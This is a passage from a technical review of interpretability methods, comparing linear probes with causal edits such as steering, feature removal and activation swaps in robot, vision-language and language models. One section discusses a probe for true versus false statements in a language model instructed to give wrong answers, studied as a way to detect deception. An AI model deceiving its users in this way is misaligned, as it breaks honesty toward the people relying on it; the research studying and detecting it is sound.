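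The best evidence for the use of a feature comes from an experiment on the part of π0.5 that processes images and language. Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with filler words and added a direction for one of ten tasks. They calculated it from the difference between activations with the real instruction and with the filler. These are the numbers of attempts, out of 150, in which the robot completed the chosen task:

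| Instruction and edit | Completed |
|---|---|
| Real instruction | 139 |
| Filler, no edit | 12 |
| Filler, direction for the chosen task | 113 |
| Filler, random direction of the same size | 6 |
| Filler, direction for another task | 2 |

The edit had the effect its content predicts, and equally large edits without that content did not. But each direction stands for a whole task, so the result doesn't show that the model has separate directions for the verb and the object. The form of the edit also mattered. In a smaller model, SmolVLA, a single direction failed in all 150 attempts, but adding a different vector at each word of the instruction worked in 26 of 50, and replacing the activations at those words worked in 44 of 50.

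### Probe directions and causal directions

A probe's weights may not point along the direction that affects behaviour, for the same reason that they don't reliably show where a brain signal is. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examined which parts of one probe's direction affected behaviour. The probe separated true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model told to give wrong answers.

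They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates the activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is how active it is. The probe's score is then roughly the sum of fᵢ(w·dᵢ). Tiwari and colleagues ranked the 16,384 features in two ways: by how closely their directions aligned with the probe, and by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to them. The top 16 features in the two rankings had only two in common. The researchers then removed different sets of 16 features and counted how many answers changed:

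| Removed | Answers changed (%) | Relative change in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Features contributing most to the probe's score | 17.6 | 0.40 |
| Features high in both rankings | 12.1 | 0.05 |
| Features best aligned with the probe | 6.1 | 0.16 |
| Random features | 0.8 | 0.00 |

Removing the features best aligned with the probe affected its score three times as much as removing those high in both rankings, but changed half as many answers. Removing the best-aligned features also took away more of the activations (13.9 per cent of their length, against 5.7), so the size of the edit does not explain why fewer answers changed. The set that did best was chosen using both the activity and the alignment of each feature, so the probe contained useful information about what drives the answer.

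Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1 per cent of answers, so the model used the direction to some extent. In a test of 800 statements, removing the features high in both rankings changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only four the other way. Accuracy fell from 40 to 33 per cent, so the edit made the model neither honest nor consistently dishonest. It mostly removed evidence for "True", as happens when zero isn't a neutral value.

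The fitting method can also make a probe point the wrong way. *Pretty Linear Liars* explains why by dividing the activations into uncorrelated components. For a probe that predicts a number, such as a year, the weight on each component is

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Ordinary least squares has λ = 0. Suppose one component has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with the target, and another has a variance of only 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001, perhaps by accident. Their weights are 0.5 and 10, so the probe points almost entirely along a component that hardly varies. With λ/n = 0.1, the weights become 0.45 and 0.01, and the probe points along the main component.

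The paper tested this on Llama-2-7B with the birth years of famous people. The experimenters swapped the activations' position along a direction between, say, someone born in the 1920s and someone born in the 1980s, and checked whether the model's predicted decade moved to match. They compared the probes with distributed alignment search, a method that trains a direction to make such swaps work:

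| Direction | Error after the swap | Angle to the direction trained on swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Regularised probe | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| Trained on swaps | 6.4 | 0° |

The model's error is 13.7 with no swap. Testing the probes on new data revealed the problem in Llama but not in the paper's toy transformer. There, the least-squares probe had only about a tenth of the regularised probe's error, even though it was useless for steering. Regularisation helps, but too much of it makes the swaps less effective again. The paper recommends choosing the regularisation strength, λ, by trying the interventions, so a good decoding score can't replace them.

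In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on both text and images. They computed the direction between a model's average activations for text and for images, then removed it while the model worked on text-only problems. In Chameleon-7B, removing it at one layer lowered accuracy by 27.6 percentage points on a task about following directions, but raised it by 5.6 points on true-or-false logic. Removing the same direction from LLaMA-7B, a comparable text-only model, lowered accuracy on the directions task by only 2 points.

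BAGEL has separate paths for understanding images and generating them, and Zhang and colleagues calculated a direction for each. Removing half of the generation direction hurt spatial tasks by 16.8 points more than it hurt the controls. A probe using only the understanding direction was 73 per cent accurate, but removing that direction did not hurt spatial tasks more than it hurt the controls. Removing 16 directions from the understanding path lowered accuracy by 19.7 points on spatial tasks and 32.3 on the controls.

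The paper describes the understanding path's spatial information as decodable but "not the causal handle". That fairly describes the edits, but the model could still be using the information. If the information shares directions with other information that the model needs for every task, removing it will harm performance on all of them. The generation direction is not purely spatial, since removing half of it also reduced BAGEL's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems by 53.6 points.

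### Edits that miss

As in experiments that silence part of an animal's brain, removing a signal may have no effect because the system has another copy. Suppose a model stores the verb in two activations, both +2 for folding and −2 for carrying. A later layer adds them and answers "fold" if the sum is positive. A probe can be perfect with all its weight on the first, which gives u = (1, 0). For a folding video, the edits along u have these effects:

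| Edit | Activations | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 2) | 4 | fold |
| Remove the part along u | (0, 2) | 2 | fold |
| Swap it with a carrying video | (−2, 2) | 0 | undecided |
| Add −5 along u | (−3, 2) | −1 | carry |

Removing the part along (1, 1)/√2 instead would take out both copies and leave (0, 0). Experimenters can check for incomplete removal by training a new probe afterwards. If they had removed only the first copy, the new probe would still decode the verb perfectly from the second activation. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model Emu3 has such copies, because edits to its early and late layers hurt almost the same tasks.

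An edit can also cover too few positions. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) swapped activations in nine vision-language models. Changing only the last position, the usual choice in text-only models, left 90 to 98 per cent of answers unchanged, while changing every position had large effects. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that information about which of two coloured squares is on the left extends across the background's tokens as well as the squares' own. Someone who swapped activations only at the squares' tokens could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the squares' order.

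Changing the activations may also have no effect because the direction is wrong. In the larger Chameleon-30B, changing the activations along the direction between text and images had no effect in any of 19 settings when Zhang and colleagues estimated that direction without real images, but produced a gap of 33.2 points between spatial and control tasks when they estimated it from real images.

For all these reasons, a null result is weak evidence that a feature is unused. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a decoder could predict how settled a model was on its next action, but steering produced the intended action only 3.6 per cent of the time, no more often than a random direction did. The paper rightly says that this does not prove the information is unused. The decoder also predicted how settled the model was on an action, whereas the steering was meant to change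 which action it chose.

### Edits that work for the wrong reason

*Pretty Linear Liars* cites a warning from Makelov and colleagues (2023) that an intervention can activate a path the network never normally uses. Suppose, for example, that a network identifies the verb by a route that involves neither of two activations. The first activation is +1 for folding and −1 for carrying, but no later part of the network uses it. The second is always 0, but if it were positive the network would answer "fold".

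The direction u = (1, 1)/√2 decodes the verb perfectly. A folding video has activations (1, 0) and a carrying video has (−1, 0), so their positions along u differ by √2. Giving the carrying video the folding video's position along u adds √2 × u = (1, 1) to its activations, which become (0, 1). The second activation is now positive, and the model answers "fold". The swap changes the answer as predicted, even though the model was not using either activation to identify the verb.

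*Pretty Linear Liars* tries to limit this risk by copying only values that occur in real inputs. This precaution is sensible but incomplete, because the swap in the example also copies a real position along u and still produces a combination, (0, 1), that never occurs. A better safeguard is that the regularised probe was fitted without using the results of any swap. It gives no weight to an activation that is always 0, so it would not find the misleading direction by itself. A method trained to make swaps work could find it, so the fairly similar directions that the two methods found in Llama are some evidence against this kind of illusion. Another check is to swap both activations completely. In the example this gives (1, 0), which leaves the answer unchanged and shows that the earlier effect was artificial.

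Large changes can also move activations outside their normal range. *What, Where, and How* (2026) points out that if activations normally follow a curve, moving them in a straight line between two moments of a video may take them outside the region that real activations occupy. In their robot experiments, Grant and colleagues found that the activations inserted at one layer were on average 46.9 units from the centre of the normal range, compared with 18.0 units for natural activations. They argue that distance alone can't explain the effect, because random activations were at least as far out and did not make the robot perform the recorded task.

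This is why the random direction is a useful control, provided it is a fair match. Removing one direction can change the activations much more than removing another of equal length, if the activations vary much more along the first. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested directions that removed as much of Chameleon's activations as the real one did. The difference between the losses on spatial and control tasks was 15.2 points for the real direction and −1.9 for the matched ones.

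But an edit can have a large effect without having the intended one. *STAGE* (2026) inserted activations for a different target object into a robot model called OpenVLA in 100 cases. On average, this moved the robot's action 1.135 units from the original. The correct action for the new target was 1.290 units from the original action and 1.344 units from the edited one, so the edit brought the robot no closer to the correct action. Measuring only how much the action changed might have made the edit look successful.

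*A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) designed a measure to address this problem for agent and patient roles in sentences. A push towards "agent" might make the model more likely to mention the dog, whatever its role. The experimenters compare two sentences, one with the dog as agent and one with the dog as patient, and measure how much the push narrows the gap between the model's scores for them. Suppose the scores are 2 and −2. A push that raises both by 1 leaves the gap at 4, so the measure is zero. A push towards "agent" that leaves the first at 2 and raises the second to 0 halves the gap. The experimenters also push towards "patient" and average the two results. They treat a result of zero as informative only if a separate check shows that the push was strong enough to affect the model's behaviour. As another control, they use a direction calculated after shuffling the role labels.

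### What nobody seems to have changed in a video model

Edits to video models have so far concerned motion and physical plausibility. For example, rescaling motion direction in LLaVA-Video improved the model's answers. Apparently no published experiment has changed the actor, verb, object or roles of an event inside a video model and checked the effect on its behaviour.

Experiments on related models come closer. Two studies cited by Grant and colleagues, one by Swann and colleagues and one by Buurmeijer and colleagues, edited the activations of π0.5 and changed which object it chose to handle. This involves an object and an action, but the robot is choosing its own action rather than recognising someone else's. For actors, *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) swapped activations between sentences such as "the linguist will see the student" and "the actor will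 see the student", to test whether the model would then name the linguist as the one who sees. The swap worked at the subject of the sentence in early layers and at the last word before the answer in later layers. An experiment on video would probably have to search over layers and positions too.

Verbs would be the easiest place to start. An experimenter could calculate a "fold" direction from videos of people folding chairs and tortillas, then use it to change the model's activations for a video of someone carrying a shirt. If the model answered that the person folded the shirt, and still named the right person and location, it would have used a verb feature that works across objects.

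Roles are harder, because there may be no single "agent" direction to push along. In the tensor-product code, the difference between "dog chases man" and "man chases dog" is

(dog − man) ⊗ (agent − patient)

The direction that reverses the roles depends on who is involved, so one calculated from dogs and men would not reverse the roles of a cat and a horse, even in a model that uses exactly this code. An experimenter would need to calculate a separate direction for each pair or swap the activations for each participant between two videos. The model should then reverse its answer to "who is chasing?" but still answer "who is on the left?" correctly.
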